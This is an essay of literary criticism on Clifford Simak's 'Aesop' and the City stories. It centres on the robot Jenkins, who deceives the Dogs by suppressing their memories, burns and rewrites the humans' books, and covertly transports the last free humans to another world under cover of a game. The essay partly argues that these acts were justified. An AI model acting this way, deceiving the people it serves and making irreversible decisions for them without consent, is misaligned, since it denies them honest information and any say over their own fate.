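# Clifford Simak's "Aesop" and the robot Jenkins as guardian of a world after humans

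## Simak, the City stories and how Jenkins came to look after the Dogs

"Aesop," a science fiction story by the American writer Clifford D. Simak, appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in December 1947 and became the seventh of the eight linked tales in his book *City* (1952). Its main character is Jenkins, a robot about seven thousand years old, who watches over a peaceful civilization of talking Dogs on an Earth that nearly all humans have left. The Dogs (the capital marks them as a people) descend from animals altered by a family named Webster, and they call any human a "webster." At the end of the story, Jenkins takes the last free websters to another world so that killing will not return to this one. Readers can see him as a good guardian or as a ruler nobody appointed. The choice depends partly on how he came to look after the Dogs, which the earlier tales describe.

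### A newspaperman's series

Simak (1904–1988) grew up on a small farm in Wisconsin and earned his living on Midwestern newspapers, from 1939 at the Minneapolis Star, writing fiction on the side. He sold a few stories to the early science fiction magazines from 1931 on, then drifted away, and returned when John W. Campbell took over Astounding in 1937. The novelist Robert Silverberg, who knew him, writes in a 1995 essay that Campbell's rationalism and no-nonsense view of the craft suited Simak, who became a regular contributor to the magazine but never one of its stars (Silverberg, in *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City*).

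Campbell printed seven of the tales in Astounding. "City", "Huddling Place", "Census" and "Desertion" came out between May and November 1944, "Paradise" and "Hobbies" in 1946, and "Aesop" at the end of 1947. He turned down the eighth, "The Trouble with Ants", which appeared in a lesser magazine, Fantastic Adventures, in January 1951 and was retitled "The Simple Way" in the book. The SF Encyclopedia's *Simak, Clifford D* and Mark R. Kelly's Black Gate review, *Stories the Dogs Tell*, both give this source correctly, though some summaries of *City* wrongly put all eight tales in Astounding. In 1952 Gnome Press, a small specialist publisher, issued the eight as a fix-up, a novel assembled from stories first published separately. Simak wrote a ninth tale, "Epilog", for a memorial volume to Campbell in 1973, and later editions of *City* often include it.

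Readers warmed to the series slowly. Astounding asked them to rank the stories in each issue, and by Silverberg's account "City" came fourth in its month, while "Huddling Place" and "Census" each came second. "Aesop" was the cover story of its issue, according to Author Wars' *Astounding Science Fiction, December 1947*, and it came first. It won narrowly, with 1.93 points against 2.00 for an installment of E. E. Smith's serial "Children of the Lens" (lower scores were better), according to the ratings column in the March issue, Astounding (1948). A reader whose letter appears on the next page ranked the serial above "Aesop". The book won the International Fantasy Award for 1953.

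Simak also wrote the Notes for the book, short commentaries by imaginary Dog scholars that introduce each tale. They turn the stories into legends that Dog families hear around the hearth on nights when the north wind blows. Afterwards the pups ask what Man is, what a city is and what a war is, and no one can tell them for certain. The scholars half doubt that humans ever existed. They dismiss travel to other planets as fantasy because they believe the stars are lights hanging in the sky. They also assume that Dogs invented robots. Black Gate points out that they infer this from how well robots suit a Dog's needs, serving as the hands that Dogs lack.

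The 1947 magazine version of "Aesop" did not include the Notes. Its readers took the story as plain narrative, and the uncertainty about Man came in with the book five years later. The Notes are therefore weak evidence of what Simak had in mind when he first wrote the story. They do show that in the finished book the Dogs, who gained most from Jenkins's care, have lost any reliable knowledge of where he and they came from.

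### The Websters, their dogs and their butler

The early tales explain how the Earth emptied. In "City", set in the 1990s, private aircraft, atomic power and hydroponic farming have made towns unnecessary, and a man named John Webster builds a house in the country, where his descendants stay. By 2117, the year of "Huddling Place", they live like landed gentry, with "robots in place of serfs", a phrase Black Gate quotes from the story. *Huddling Place*, a plot summary on a website devoted to Simak's work, describes one of these robots, Jenkins, as a "faithful retainer".

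The head of the house in that year is Jerome Webster, a surgeon and an authority on the Martian body. He receives an urgent call from Mars saying that his old friend Juwain, a Martian philosopher, will die unless Jerome operates. Juwain is about to complete a philosophy that might advance humanity a hundred thousand years in two generations. But Jerome, like many people of his time, has developed a terror of leaving home. *City by Clifford D. Simak* (Coats, 2019) attributes the decisive step to the butler, Jenkins. When a ship arrives to collect Jerome, Jenkins does not tell him, because he believes his master would never leave the house. Juwain dies and the philosophy is lost.

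Jenkins first makes a major decision for someone else while he is still a household servant. It is an odd case of paternalism, which usually means interfering with people, or deciding for them, without their consent and for their own good. Jenkins guesses what Jerome wants and acts on the guess without checking it, but he isn't trying to improve Jerome or protect him from a bad choice. Jerome's illness makes the guess reasonable, but the consequences of being wrong were enormous, and Jenkins could have settled the matter by asking a single question.

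The family's later account of the affair leaves out Jenkins. In "Census", set more than sixty years later, Jerome's grandson Bruce tells a guest that Juwain died "because my grandfather couldn't go to Mars", in the text printed in Astounding (1944). He does not mention Jenkins, the butler, who is still in the house and is about to show the guest up to bed.

Bruce Webster gives dogs speech through surgery and grafting, since their throats and tongues are not made for talking. (Coats calls the method genetic engineering, but in the story Bruce only hopes the change will be inherited, and he thinks he may need another twenty years to find out.) He is also trying out lenses so that dogs can learn to read. His guest, a census taker named Richard Grant, guesses that the dogs are a kind of amends for Juwain, a second chance at a new way of thinking, and Bruce agrees. He argues that man has always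 been the only thinking race and would have gone further and faster with a partner whose mind worked differently, because each could have checked the other's ideas. For the same reason, he does not want the dogs to become imitation humans. Nathaniel, the dog who brings Grant home, says Bruce has told him to think dog thoughts, not human ones.

Nathaniel's dog thoughts are not yet very peaceful. He is chasing a squirrel when Grant meets him, and he soon invites Grant to shoot it, then proposes a whole day's hunting. Talking dogs are therefore not naturally peaceful, and the Dogs had to develop the order that Jenkins later defends, in which they help other animals learn to speak and end nearly all killing among them. Nathaniel also boasts that dogs see and hear things at night that would scare people stiff. In later tales these things turn out to be real. They are cobblies, creatures from parallel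 Earths, and Jenkins eventually takes the websters to one of those worlds.

In "Census" a robot called Oscar, not Jenkins, looks after the dogs and bathes them. Jenkins belongs to the humans and has served four generations of them. The only power he visibly exercises is over whiskey. On a doctor's orders, he waters the drinks of Bruce's father, Thomas, who is about to turn eighty-six. Thomas can taste the water and resents it, but he says nothing to Jenkins because he blames the doctor. Later that night, Thomas persuades Grant to give him an undiluted glass.

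The SF Encyclopedia admires Jenkins as a character but calls his behaviour in the early tales "uncomfortably Stepin-Fetchit-like". Stepin Fetchit was the stage name of Lincoln Perry, a Black American film actor who made his name in the 1920s and 1930s playing slow, shuffling servants, and the complaint is that Simak based his robot on a racist stock figure. The Jenkins of "Census" is not slow or foolish, but he is servile. He says "sir" in nearly every speech, and when Thomas shouts at him for standing about while a guest has no drink, he says "Yes, sir" and vanishes. This servility matters later, because Simak first imagined the guardian of "Aesop" as having no wishes apart from those of a master. Jenkins is guided mostly by loyalty to the Websters, and does not seem to work under fixed rules of the kind that Isaac Asimov was giving his robots in the same magazine. Black Gate finds no noticeable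 influence of Asimov's robots on Simak's.

Most humans leave Earth in the next two tales. In "Desertion", set more than a century after "Census", Kent Fowler and his old dog Towser take on the bodies of a Jovian life-form to explore Jupiter. They find their minds so much enlarged, and the planet so beautiful, that they cannot bear to come back. In "Paradise", Fowler returns five years later to tell everyone. Tyler Webster, who by then governs the Earth, fears that the news will end humanity and tries to suppress it. He fails, partly because a group of human mutants, far cleverer than ordinary people, have had Juwain's philosophy all along. The philosophy gives one person a full grasp of another's point of view. Once people have it, Fowler can make them see what he saw, and most people leave for Jupiter.

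### What Jon Webster left to Jenkins

"Hobbies" takes place long afterwards. The summary *Hobbies*, taken from Robert Ewald's book on Simak, puts the gap at a thousand years, while Coats puts it at almost two thousand. The longer figure fits better with Jenkins's age, which Ewald gives as two thousand. About five thousand people remain, in Geneva, with robots to serve them and nothing they need to do. Government, law, trade, religion and the family have gone, and people fill their days with hobbies. Jon Webster's hobby is writing a history of Geneva. His former wife, Sara, is tired of this life and chooses the Sleep, a state of suspended animation, in the hope of waking to something better. Their son Tom has already left to live in the woods.

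Jon visits the old family house and finds the Dogs living there with Jenkins. They are, in Ewald's words, "delighted to serve a Webster again". One of the Dogs, Ebenezer, cures Jon's warts. Jenkins tells Jon what has happened over the past thousand years or more: the Dogs have developed psychic powers and keep a listening watch for cobblies, the mutants have shut themselves in their castles, and robots without masters are out in the country building machines for some purpose of their own. The Dogs have also started to civilize the wolves. This work grows into the Brotherhood of Beasts, the order in which the Dogs help the other animals to speak and live in peace.

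Jenkins then asks Jon for help, telling him that the Dogs and robots need human leadership again if they are to build a civilization on the brotherhood of animals. Jenkins has gone years without a master and the work is well begun, yet he wants to hand it over. His request is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted power, and it shows that he thought a Webster's role was to lead.

Jon refuses because he has seen what humans have done with their freedom and does not think them fit to lead anyone. In the line that Ewald quotes, the Dogs' new path "must not be tainted by the stale breath of man's thinking". Jon returns to Geneva, sets off the mechanism that seals the city, and takes the Sleep, intending it to last for ever. Bruce Webster had told his dogs to keep to their own thoughts, but he also wanted them as partners, and Jon gives up that partnership. He decides the future of both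 species in an afternoon or so, on the basis of a visit. He does not ask the Dogs, who have just welcomed him with delight, and Ewald reports no vote among the people of Geneva.

In Ewald's summary, Jon doesn't explicitly ask Jenkins to do anything. The summary includes Jenkins's plea for leadership, Jon's refusal and the sealing of the city, but no order to guard the Dogs or keep humans away from them. A summary can easily leave out a line of dialogue, so Jon may still have given such an order. In the SF Encyclopedia, Jenkins is "left to monitor" the Dogs' development, without naming anyone who told him to. At most, these accounts support the view that Jon made clear he wanted the Dogs to have their chance without human interference, and then went where Jenkins could no longer question him.

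Jenkins took on the rest himself, and he had started well before Jon's visit. He took over the care of the dogs from Oscar somewhere between "Census" and "Hobbies", most likely because the humans had gone and he had stayed with the house. Jon's refusal made the arrangement permanent. It also gave Jenkins a purpose that he could trace to a Webster, which, given his loyalties, probably counted for as much as an order. But Jon's wish that humans should not lead the Dogs is much narrower than permission to decide where humans may live, and nothing in Ewald's account of "Hobbies" gives Jenkins that permission.

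Jon's plan also failed to cover everyone. Closing Geneva contained only the people inside, the Geneva sleepers, who stay on Earth in suspended animation through everything that follows; Jenkins wakes Jon to ask his advice in *The Simple Way*. Tom Webster was already outside the city, living off the land, and the free websters of "Aesop" are, as Coats notes, descendants of humans whom the sealing missed. By the time that tale opens, they have lived among the Dogs for some five thousand years, with Jenkins looking after both.

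## What happens in "Aesop"

The story opens with a cobbly, a grey shape that is hard to see, creeping home along a cliff to a den that is no longer there. The river has shifted, and swallows have nested on rock that used to be bare. The cobbly had recited a formula to reach another world and thought it had failed, but now realizes that it worked. This world is full of living things that perhaps cannot run very fast or hide very well. Simak soon makes clear in *Ciudad*, the Spanish edition of *City*, that the cobbly is a scout. Others plan to follow it one at a time, well apart, to avoid alarming the prey. Nothing in the story shows that Jenkins ever learns about these others.

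In the next scene, which could come from a fable, a wolf and a bear meet under an oak and gossip about some odd recent deaths, in which the killer ate nothing. Tradition credits the ancient Greek storyteller Aesop with fables in which talking animals act out human failings, as the wolf and bear do here. The bear deplores killing but admits to licking up an ant or two. The wolf complains that the food they get doesn't taste like meat, and when the bear asks how he would know, he stammers and blames his grandfather.

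In the Notes, the Dog scholars have recovered part of an old book called *Aesop*, which they take for tales about the brotherhood of animals. They do not know what "Aesop" means. One of them, Tige, is almost alone in believing that humans existed, and he counts the shared title as evidence that humans made the legend. Most of his colleagues disagree but have no better explanation.

### A peace with wardens

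The Brotherhood of Beasts lives by rules called the Canons, which forbid taking any life. The bear takes this to include insects. The wolf points out that fleas are alive, yet the Dogs are working on a better flea powder.

Feeding stations replace hunting by handing out a paste that supposedly has all the food value of meat. A robot or a webster runs each one. Black Gate puts mutants in charge of them, but the mutants have long since shut themselves away. The webster at the wolf's station asked for the job because he was tired of wandering about with nothing to do. Robot doctors treat sick and injured animals. Another robot, Ichabod, combs his Dog, Joshua, and works with him on the physics of time.

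The peace also depends on policing. The wolf's grandfather could still catch a deer now and then because there were fewer wardens in his day. A weasel remembers eating mice and would like to again, but it fears the Dogs and the thousand eyes that watch for killing. Animals that killed in the past were punished under the Dogs' rule. So the Dogs are guardians themselves. They feed and heal the other animals, teach them a new psychology and decide which appetites they may satisfy. Simak shows no wolf or weasel with any say in the Canons.

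This system leads to overpopulation, because foxes and wolves no longer kill rabbits, lions no longer kill deer, and the robot doctors have stopped disease and injury from limiting the animals' numbers. Jenkins reflects that humans used to take care of the problem by killing whatever crossed their path. He and the Dogs have discussed it until they are sick of it. Joshua fears that crowding will bring a wave of crime and return the animals to where they began, and he hopes to find room for them on other worlds.

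Joshua and Ichabod found those worlds while trying to travel into the past. Joshua privately thinks the old robot's brain is failing, and he wanted to go back and check Jenkins's stories about a house, a family and a sealed dome among mountains across the sea. He and Ichabod tried forty ways and concluded that there is no past to visit. Anyone who moves back along the line of time arrives in a different world, perhaps with the same trees and hills, but with its own history. Each world stays inside its own second and moves along with it. Jenkins compares this to a log floating down a river, always in the same water while the banks change. Joshua agrees, but says the worlds are fixed more firmly than a log. He also reckons that a second may be enough to separate one world from the next. At one world per second, the seven thousand years of Jenkins's life alone would account for about 220 billion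 worlds. Cobblies live in some of them, and others may be empty.

In the next tale, according to *The Simple Way*, the Dogs run a lottery that sends animals to other worlds to relieve the crowding. Simak opens that tale with a raccoon named Archie, who is hiding from the wardens, apparently because he was drawn. The Dogs therefore have the idea of moving creatures off the Earth to keep its peace before Jenkins acts on it.

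Joshua does not mention another consequence of his result. If nobody can visit the past, the Dogs cannot check what Jenkins tells them about it or notice what he leaves out, unless they ask the wild robots, with whom they have few dealings.

### What Jenkins hides, and from whom

He leaves out a lot. When Jon Webster sealed Geneva, he forgot his son, who had gone out that morning with a small band carrying bows and arrows to play at being cavemen. The game turned serious and lasted a thousand years, until Jenkins and the Dogs found the band's descendants in Europe and brought them to the Webster house. According to a summary of the book by EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases, "Aesop" takes place five thousand years after the city was sealed, so the websters have been in Jenkins's care for about four thousand. (In the Spanish text, Jenkins says five hundred years have passed since Jon's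 visit, which must be a mistake because it leaves no room for the thousand years in the wild.) A few hundred websters are alive when the story begins.

Jenkins raised the websters to be harmless. He took away their weapons and then worked to remove the idea of weapons. He re-edited the books he could make safe, burned the rest, and taught the websters to read, sing and think from what was left. The new books contained no war and no history, because he believes that history is hatred. The websters are good-natured, rather idle people who do not know that their ancestors ever fought.

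Jenkins also worked to make the Dogs forget what humans were. When the band came back from Europe, the Dogs still knew, and they thought of humans as gods. They built houses for them and told stories by the fire about the day when Man would return and pat them on the head. Jenkins thought this was wrong, because humans had not earned worship and the Dogs were already doing better than humans had. Over many years he suppressed the legends and clouded the Dogs' memories, until they took "webster" for the real name of the species. In the Notes, Tige suspects that the Dogs' own pride helped them forget. Some of the legends must have survived, since the Dogs of the Notes are still telling them.

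It is uncertain what Jon Webster would have thought of this. Jenkins remembers that Jon, on the night he visited, told him to leave the Dogs alone. If he remembers correctly, that was something like an order to interfere less, and editing a people's memory fits it badly. Jon had also lain down in Geneva picturing the Dogs at their firesides with Man as their god, and had thought it would be better that way. Jenkins could not have known this, but he spent years undoing what Jon hoped for. Some nights he sits in his rocking chair feeling like a traitor, and wonders whether he had the right and whether the Websters would have liked it.

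Jenkins keeps the secret imperfectly. The bear has heard from a Dog that Jenkins says websters are really called men, but when the wolf asks what men are, the bear cannot explain. On the evening of Jenkins's seven-thousandth birthday, when Joshua and Ichabod call on him, he nearly gives the secret away. He tells them that his brain will fail one day and that he wants Joshua to understand about the websters. He begins to describe the great thing the websters once did for the Dogs, then catches himself and pretends to be a muddled old machine. He tells Joshua to take care of the websters and above all to watch them, but doesn't explain why. Joshua tells Jenkins that the Dogs will always need him and could not go on without him.

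### The robin and the wolf

Earlier that day a young webster named Peter, probably the keeper of the wolf's feeding station, was whittling a straight stick. He had worked out for himself that a bent branch and a cord would throw it farther and harder than his arm could. When a squirrel asked what it was for, he called it a kind of game. The wolf and the squirrel wanted to see it hit something, and the squirrel picked a robin in a tree. Peter shot, and the robin fell dead.

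Peter, a webster, is appalled that he has killed the robin by accident. He says that he had never aimed at anything alive. The squirrel runs off to tell Jenkins, and the wolf offers to catch and kill it before it can, even though the Dogs have been civilizing wolves for thousands of years. Peter stops him because one death is enough. The wolf then eats the robin to get rid of the evidence and remarks that he and Peter are very much alike.

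Jenkins hears only the squirrel's version. He astonishes the others by knowing at once what the weapon is, and he thinks of the nursery rhyme in which the sparrow kills Cock Robin with a bow and arrow. He sees the bow as the first step toward war. He tells Joshua that he will ask the mutants for help, and has Ichabod move his brain case into a new body, a birthday present from the Dogs, who had asked the wild robots to build it. Jenkins had meant to wear it only on special occasions. He discovers that it lets him sense the minds of the creatures around him.

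Jenkins does most of his reasoning on the walk to the mutants' castle. He thinks Peter will have to be punished, but that this would settle nothing, because all humans can do what one has done, and he believes they will. Four thousand years of careful schooling have ended in a bow, so he decides the schooling was a waste of time. The bow also settles his old doubts about deceiving the Dogs. Yet on the same walk he senses the weasel's longing for mice and, soon after, an owl's thoughts of killing. He takes these as signs of how close the animals still are to their old ways, but he does not conclude that weasels or owls must go.

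The castle is empty, and the furniture is thick with dust. One inner door opens onto a yellow desert under a huge blue sun, and Jenkins understands that the mutants left the Earth long ago through doors like this one, to planets of other stars. He slams the door shut. Black Gate treats the mutants' worlds as the answer to the story's problem, but Jenkins never uses their doors, and Simak does not show him considering them for the websters. He comes down the steps with his mind half made up. No one can help him, and he must stop the humans from interfering with the Dogs' work, though he does not yet know how.

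The method comes from the cobbly. Peter is walking with the wolf to the Webster house, where he means to confess, when the wolf says that something is following them. Moments later the wolf is dead and the cobbly is crouching over him. Peter's first arrow passes straight through its face. The second stops, quivers and drops, and the bow snaps as he draws the third. He throws it aside and advances with his bare hands. The cobbly has never met hatred like Peter's, and the hatred hurts it like a whip.

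Jenkins senses the hatred and terror from far off and runs towards them. When he arrives, the cobbly is already backing away from Peter, so he has no part in driving it off. The cobbly is frantically trying to remember something, and Jenkins follows its search through his new senses. It finds a formula made of words, symbols and thoughts, a mental exercise that acts on the body. It thinks the formula and disappears. Jenkins now has the formula in his own mind, with the right inflection, and he pushes it down at once because it would work on him too.

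Jenkins tells Peter the truth about the cobbly, which caused all the strange deaths until Peter was strong enough to frighten it home. When Peter complains that his string broke, Jenkins offers to show him how to make a stronger one and suggests a steel point for the arrow. Peter does not know the word "arrow," so Jenkins explains that the weapon is called a bow and arrow and that Peter was not the first to make one. About an hour earlier, the bow had seemed to Jenkins like the end of everything, so he has probably decided by now that the websters are going somewhere they will need it. He tells Peter none of this, and neither of them mentions the robin. Choosing his words slowly, Jenkins makes sure that Peter will be at the websters' picnic in a week. Peter stays behind to sit with the wolf until dawn.

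### The picnic

Simak skips the week and resumes the story at the picnic, where all the websters living free on Earth gather once a year. Jenkins always brings a surprise. This year he seats them in a half circle with their baskets and some bows and arrows, and asks them to look at him and try to guess what he is thinking. A girl asks whether it is a new game, and he says it is, or something like it.

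Jenkins feels the young people's minds open to his, recalls the cobbly's formula and thinks it as plainly as he can. Nothing seems to happen, and he believes he has failed. Then he notices a daisy where a small red flower had been, and a meadow that was not there when he closed his eyes. The girl is disappointed and asks if that is all, and Jenkins says yes. The young men go off to try the bows, and he warns them not to point the arrows at one another.

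The websters experience their removal only as a guessing game they agreed to play. Jenkins had a week in which he could have told them what he feared, asked Peter, who had shown some conscience, what he thought should happen, or consulted Joshua, who was already looking for empty worlds. Simak shows him doing none of this, and no scene shows him telling the Dogs what he is about to do or saying goodbye to them. In the next tale, according to *The Simple Way*, the Dogs' leader has to learn the history of Man and Dog from an ancient wild robot, so Jenkins evidently left them no account of it. Jenkins also removes the websters, the only creatures in the story whose hatred frightens a cobbly, although other cobblies are waiting to cross.

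The websters are the last free humans on Earth, but the Geneva sleepers, who are also human, stay behind. Jenkins knows about the sleepers, since he thinks of human dreams buried in Geneva, but he does not consider whether they might wake one day and make bows of their own.

Jenkins goes with the websters and plans to stay. His picnic basket holds carefully sorted packets of seeds, and he thinks about what "we" shall need for the gardens and the hunting to come. He leaves behind the house that he would not let the Dogs replace, and the Dogs, who said that they could not manage without him. He may have had no choice about crossing, since the formula seems to carry whoever thinks it, but Simak does not show him looking for a way to send the websters alone or to come back.

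While the women unpack the lunch, Jenkins sits in the sun and goes over what he will have to say. The food must last a day or two, until they find fish and plants they can eat. He will explain why they are on their own now and encourage them to do what they most want to do. He should also warn them about cobblies, but that worries him less, because humans deal roughly with anything that gets in their way, and he feels sorry for the cobblies. The story ends before he has told them anything.

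## The case that Jenkins is a good guardian

Many years after he finished the series, Simak said he had written it "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". In the same statement, which Silverberg quotes, Simak called the series a sort of wish fulfillment, a world with the gentleness, kindness and courage he thought the real one needed. He said he had given the dogs and robots the characters of people he would gladly have had around him, and that he could not have used humans instead because real people did not behave that way.

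Jenkins is therefore the kind of companion Simak wanted, and the peace he protects is close to the world Simak wished for. The case for him starts with Simak's intent but needs more, because an author can mean a character to be good and still write him doing something wrong. Simak had Jenkins himself wonder whether he had the right to deceive the Dogs.

The case for Jenkins is stronger because he chooses what he does. In *Towards Posthuman Personhood*, Dewan (2021) assesses the robots of Asimov and Simak against six criteria of personhood from the philosophers Mary Anne Warren and Susan Leigh Anderson: sentience, emotion, reason, the capacity to communicate, self-awareness and moral agency. Asimov's Three Laws, which forbid a robot to harm humans and require it to obey them, keep many of his robots from meeting all six, but in Dewan's view Simak's robots meet every one. If Jenkins were unable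 to hurt anyone, he would deserve no credit for sparing the websters. Nothing in "Aesop" suggests that he is unable to, and he spares them when he thinks they are about to ruin thousands of years of work.

On his walk to the mutants' castle he thinks in fragments and never lays out a complete argument. Put together, his reasons run roughly like this:

1. Humans left to themselves will invent killing again.
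2. The Dogs would learn it from them, or would defer to humans who did it.
3. The Brotherhood cannot survive that.
4. No gentler safeguard would prevent it.
5. Of the measures that would prevent it, taking the websters to another world harms them least.

If all five hold, and if the Brotherhood is worth keeping, Jenkins did the right thing. The Brotherhood's value is the easiest to grant. Animals that used to eat one another now talk, and robot doctors treat them when they are ill, though the wolves are tired of eating paste and the rabbits are multiplying. The animals also far outnumber the websters, of whom there are only a few hundred.

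### Do humans always come back to killing?

The claim about humans is much harder to accept. In *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, Sýkora (2021) reads "Aesop" as showing that solving problems by killing is an inherent human trait. The killing of the robin is not the only support for this in *City*. Tom Webster's friends came from Geneva, where nobody had to fight for anything, but they took bows and arrows along for fun. When Jenkins wakes Jon Webster in the next tale and asks how to deal with the ants taking over the Earth, Jon suggests poison. Ewald concludes, in *The Simple Way*, that the human race's only solution is to kill whoever stands in its way.

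Peter is weak evidence for an inborn tendency to solve problems by killing. He made the bow to throw a stick farther, the squirrel picked the target, and the result appalled him. If his bow shows any inborn tendency, it is closer to tinkering than to violence.

Peter's fight with the cobbly is more troubling. When it killed the wolf, Peter hated the cobbly so fiercely that it fled, though nobody had taught him to hate and Jenkins had burned or rewritten every book from which the websters might have learned to. But the cobbly had just killed his companion and might have killed him next, and many people who would never start a war would feel the same hatred.

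Sýkora also quotes a passage from "Paradise" that counts against an inborn trait. In it, no man has killed another for 125 years, and killing has played no part in deciding human affairs for more than a thousand. (The thousand years cannot be right, since the first tale takes place in the 1990s and "Paradise" only a few centuries later, but the 125 years fits.) So a whole planet had given up murder without Jenkins to raise its people and, as far as Simak tells us, without anyone burning their history books. The websters, whom Jenkins kept from any knowledge of war, still produced a bow, and Peter might not have aimed it at the robin if he had known what an arrow was. Two cases prove little, but people who remember what weapons did may be safer than people who have never heard of them, which is the opposite of what Jenkins assumed.

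A defender of Jenkins can reply, with good reason, that the passage in "Paradise" is about men killing men, while the Canons forbid taking any life. The Brotherhood therefore needs far more from humans than peace among themselves. Humans who had abolished murder but still went fishing would be killers by the Dogs' standard. Jon Webster's people had long since stopped killing one another, yet he still thought of poison when Jenkins asked him about ants.

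The defender can also drop the word "inherent". Jenkins has to plan for thousands of years, so he only needs to be right that some webster will eventually make a weapon and that others will copy it. If there were always about three hundred websters, with a new generation every twenty-five years, then about 48,000 of them passed through Jenkins's care in four thousand years, and Simak mentions only one who made a bow. Something that rare is hardly a trait of the species, but one bow-maker may be enough, because a bow is easy to copy. At the picnic, the young men go off to try the bows as soon as the guessing game is over.

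The cobbly caused the deaths that the wolf and the bear gossip about, so humans did not bring killing back to the Brotherhood, or at least not by themselves. The animals also still want to kill. The weasel wants its mice, and the wolf offers to kill the squirrel as a favour to Peter. Humans may well kill again, but they are not the only source of killing, so Jenkins needs some further reason to treat them differently from weasels.

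In "Census", Bruce Webster remarks, in a line that Sýkora quotes, that but "for speech and hands, we might be dogs and dogs be men". If he is right, humans are dangerous because of what they can make, and their characters are no worse than anyone else's. A warden can stop a weasel, but he would have much more trouble with a village of archers. The Dogs now have speech too, and robots for hands, and Simak shows them making no weapons. This counts in Jenkins's favour because it suggests that the Dogs can hold this kind of power safely. But the Dogs descend from animals like Nathaniel, who wanted to spend a whole day hunting. If teaching could change them so much, better teaching might have done the same for the websters.

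So the evidence for an inborn urge to kill is thin. But at this step Jenkins needs only the more modest prediction that humans living among the animals would eventually kill some of them again, and that prediction looks sound.

### What a bow could do to the Brotherhood

Jenkins had reason to fear that the Dogs would defer to humans. He had seen them treat humans as gods, and in "Hobbies" they were delighted to have a Webster to serve after centuries without one. Such Dogs might have accepted killing if Man did it. By the time of "Aesop", Jenkins had made them forget what humans had been, and a Dog who thinks of websters as amiable idlers has little reason to obey one. The danger would return if the Dogs learned the truth. They could, because the bear has already picked up the word "men" from a Dog, although he cannot explain it.

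The death of the robin is better evidence that killing spreads by example. Within a few minutes, the squirrel, which had as much to fear from arrows as any bird, chose the target, and the wolf ate the body and offered to commit a second killing to hide the first. But neither is a Dog, and Simak shows no Dog tempted by the bow. The squirrel also ran straight to Jenkins to report what had happened, which is how a peace kept by wardens should work.

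The Brotherhood had survived killings before. The wolf's grandfather caught a deer now and then, the Dogs punished animals that killed, and the animals gossiped about the cobbly's victims without the order collapsing. Jenkins therefore probably didn't believe that one more death would destroy it. His fear makes more sense if he was thinking about what the bow would lead to. Weapons would let a few killers defy many wardens, and other animals would see them get away with it. Joshua already worries that crowding alone could set off a wave of crime, so the peace was under strain before Peter made his bow. Jenkins's prediction is plausible, but it is never tested in "Aesop" because he removes the websters within about a week.

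### Gentler safeguards and the cost of the removal

Jenkins relied on education for four thousand years before he gave up on it and turned to removal. But he tried only one kind of education, which depended on ignorance, and never told the websters what their ancestors had done. The wardens already watched wolves and weasels, and Simak doesn't explain why they could not have watched a few hundred websters too. Jenkins might also have kept the websters at a distance, since Tom Webster's descendants had lived in Europe for a thousand years, apparently without harming the Dogs.

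The best argument for what Jenkins did is that each of these safeguards would have needed someone to maintain it more or less for ever. He expected his brain to fail one day, and he had not managed to tell Joshua why the websters needed watching. After his death, perhaps nobody on Earth would have known what a bow could lead to, largely because he had kept the secret so well. He therefore had good reason to prefer a protection that would work without him.

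The removal was also mild for a lasting measure. The Canons ruled out killing the websters. Jenkins could perhaps have put them to sleep like the people of Geneva, but that would have kept them alive while taking away everything else they had. The removal left them alive, awake and together, on an Earth where they could do what they most wanted. Jenkins did not punish Peter. He packed seeds for their gardens and left the house he loved to go with them, which he would not have done if he had only wanted to be rid of a nuisance.

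Jenkins did run a serious risk with the websters' lives. He got the formula from a cobbly, so he had good reason to expect cobblies at the other end, and the websters had only enough food for a day or two. If they had landed in midwinter, or in a desert like the one behind the mutants' door, many of them might have died. Jenkins may have gone ahead to look during the week that Simak skips, but at the picnic he briefly believes that the formula has failed, which suggests he was using it for the first time. Removing the websters was probably the least harmful lasting measure open to him, but he seems to have taken too little care with a few hundred lives at risk.

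### Tyler Webster and the rule against killing

Sýkora argues that in Simak's work deontology always wins over utilitarianism. Deontology judges an act by whether it follows a duty or rule, and utilitarianism judges it by how much good or harm results. His example is Tyler Webster in "Paradise", who sees that Fowler's news of Jupiter will end the human race and that he could prevent this by killing Fowler. Tyler considers it but refuses, because it would break the rule against killing that people had kept for 125 years. In Sýkora's reading, even the survival of humanity does not justify killing one man.

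The example is less clear than it looks, because the people who go to Jupiter do not die. They gain sharper minds and great happiness, but the human form of life ends, along with its ideals and dreams. A utilitarian who counted only happiness might also have spared Fowler, and might even have helped him spread his message. Tyler's restraint shows how strong the rule is only because he cares so much about humanity as such.

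Jenkins keeps to this rule in the plainest sense, since he kills nobody. Like Tyler, he holds back the truth to protect a way of life but stops short of killing for it. Tyler had no way to get what he wanted without killing, but Jenkins found one when he read the cobbly's mind.

The removal fits the rule much less well if the rule is meant to minimize killing. Jenkins helps Peter improve his bow and expects the websters to hunt in the new world. Sýkora thinks that humanity will repeat its history there until it comes full circle, and that this could happen on world after world without end. If that is right, the wars will come too, and Jenkins will have saved the robins of one Earth by moving the killing to the next. A strict deontologist can accept this because Jenkins will not do the killing himself, but it is an awkward defence of Jenkins because he decided on the removal by thinking about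 consequences.

### Misanthropy or a second chance

How far readers side with Jenkins depends partly on what they think Simak believed about people. Silverberg calls *City* "basically an excursion into misanthropy", written by a warm and kindly man who had lost patience with his own species. Sharp (2023), in *A Pastoral Philosophy of Clifford D. Simak*, also sees a book in which humanity fails repeated tests, and connects it with the Second World War. He reports that Simak said in an interview that he could not bear a future dominated by humans. If they are right, Jenkins's view of humans is close to Simak's, which helps explain why Simak treats him so gently. It does not strengthen Jenkins's argument, because Simak chose to have Peter invent the bow, and a writer who expects the worst of people can write characters who confirm it.

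Sýkora finds more hope in the removal. Humans can't stop killing, so they can continue only by starting again somewhere else, and Jenkins gives them the chance. (He calls the new world extraterrestrial, but in the story it is another Earth.) He also speculates that this ending was a compromise with Campbell, who wanted science fiction to be optimistic and may have disliked the idea that humanity was bound to die out. But the hope was probably Simak's own, since Sharp also finds the hope that a small remnant of humanity can try again in other stories by Simak, who grew more optimistic after *City*.

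Canavan (2016), in *After Humanity*, compares *City* with Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos*, a novel in which humans evolve into small-brained animals rather like sea lions. He argues that both books have a "submerged" humanism beneath their surface pessimism and hostility to humans. Jenkins provides some evidence for this reading. The rule he defends has human origins, since people had stopped killing one another long before the Dogs had any Canons, and Sýkora himself describes the Dogs as carrying on ideals that humans never managed to fulfil. Jenkins spent his first centuries in a human household and probably learned his own horror of killing there. He does not trust the websters with the Earth, but he still teaches them, feeds them and goes with them to help them start again, so "misanthropy" seems too strong a word for his attitude.

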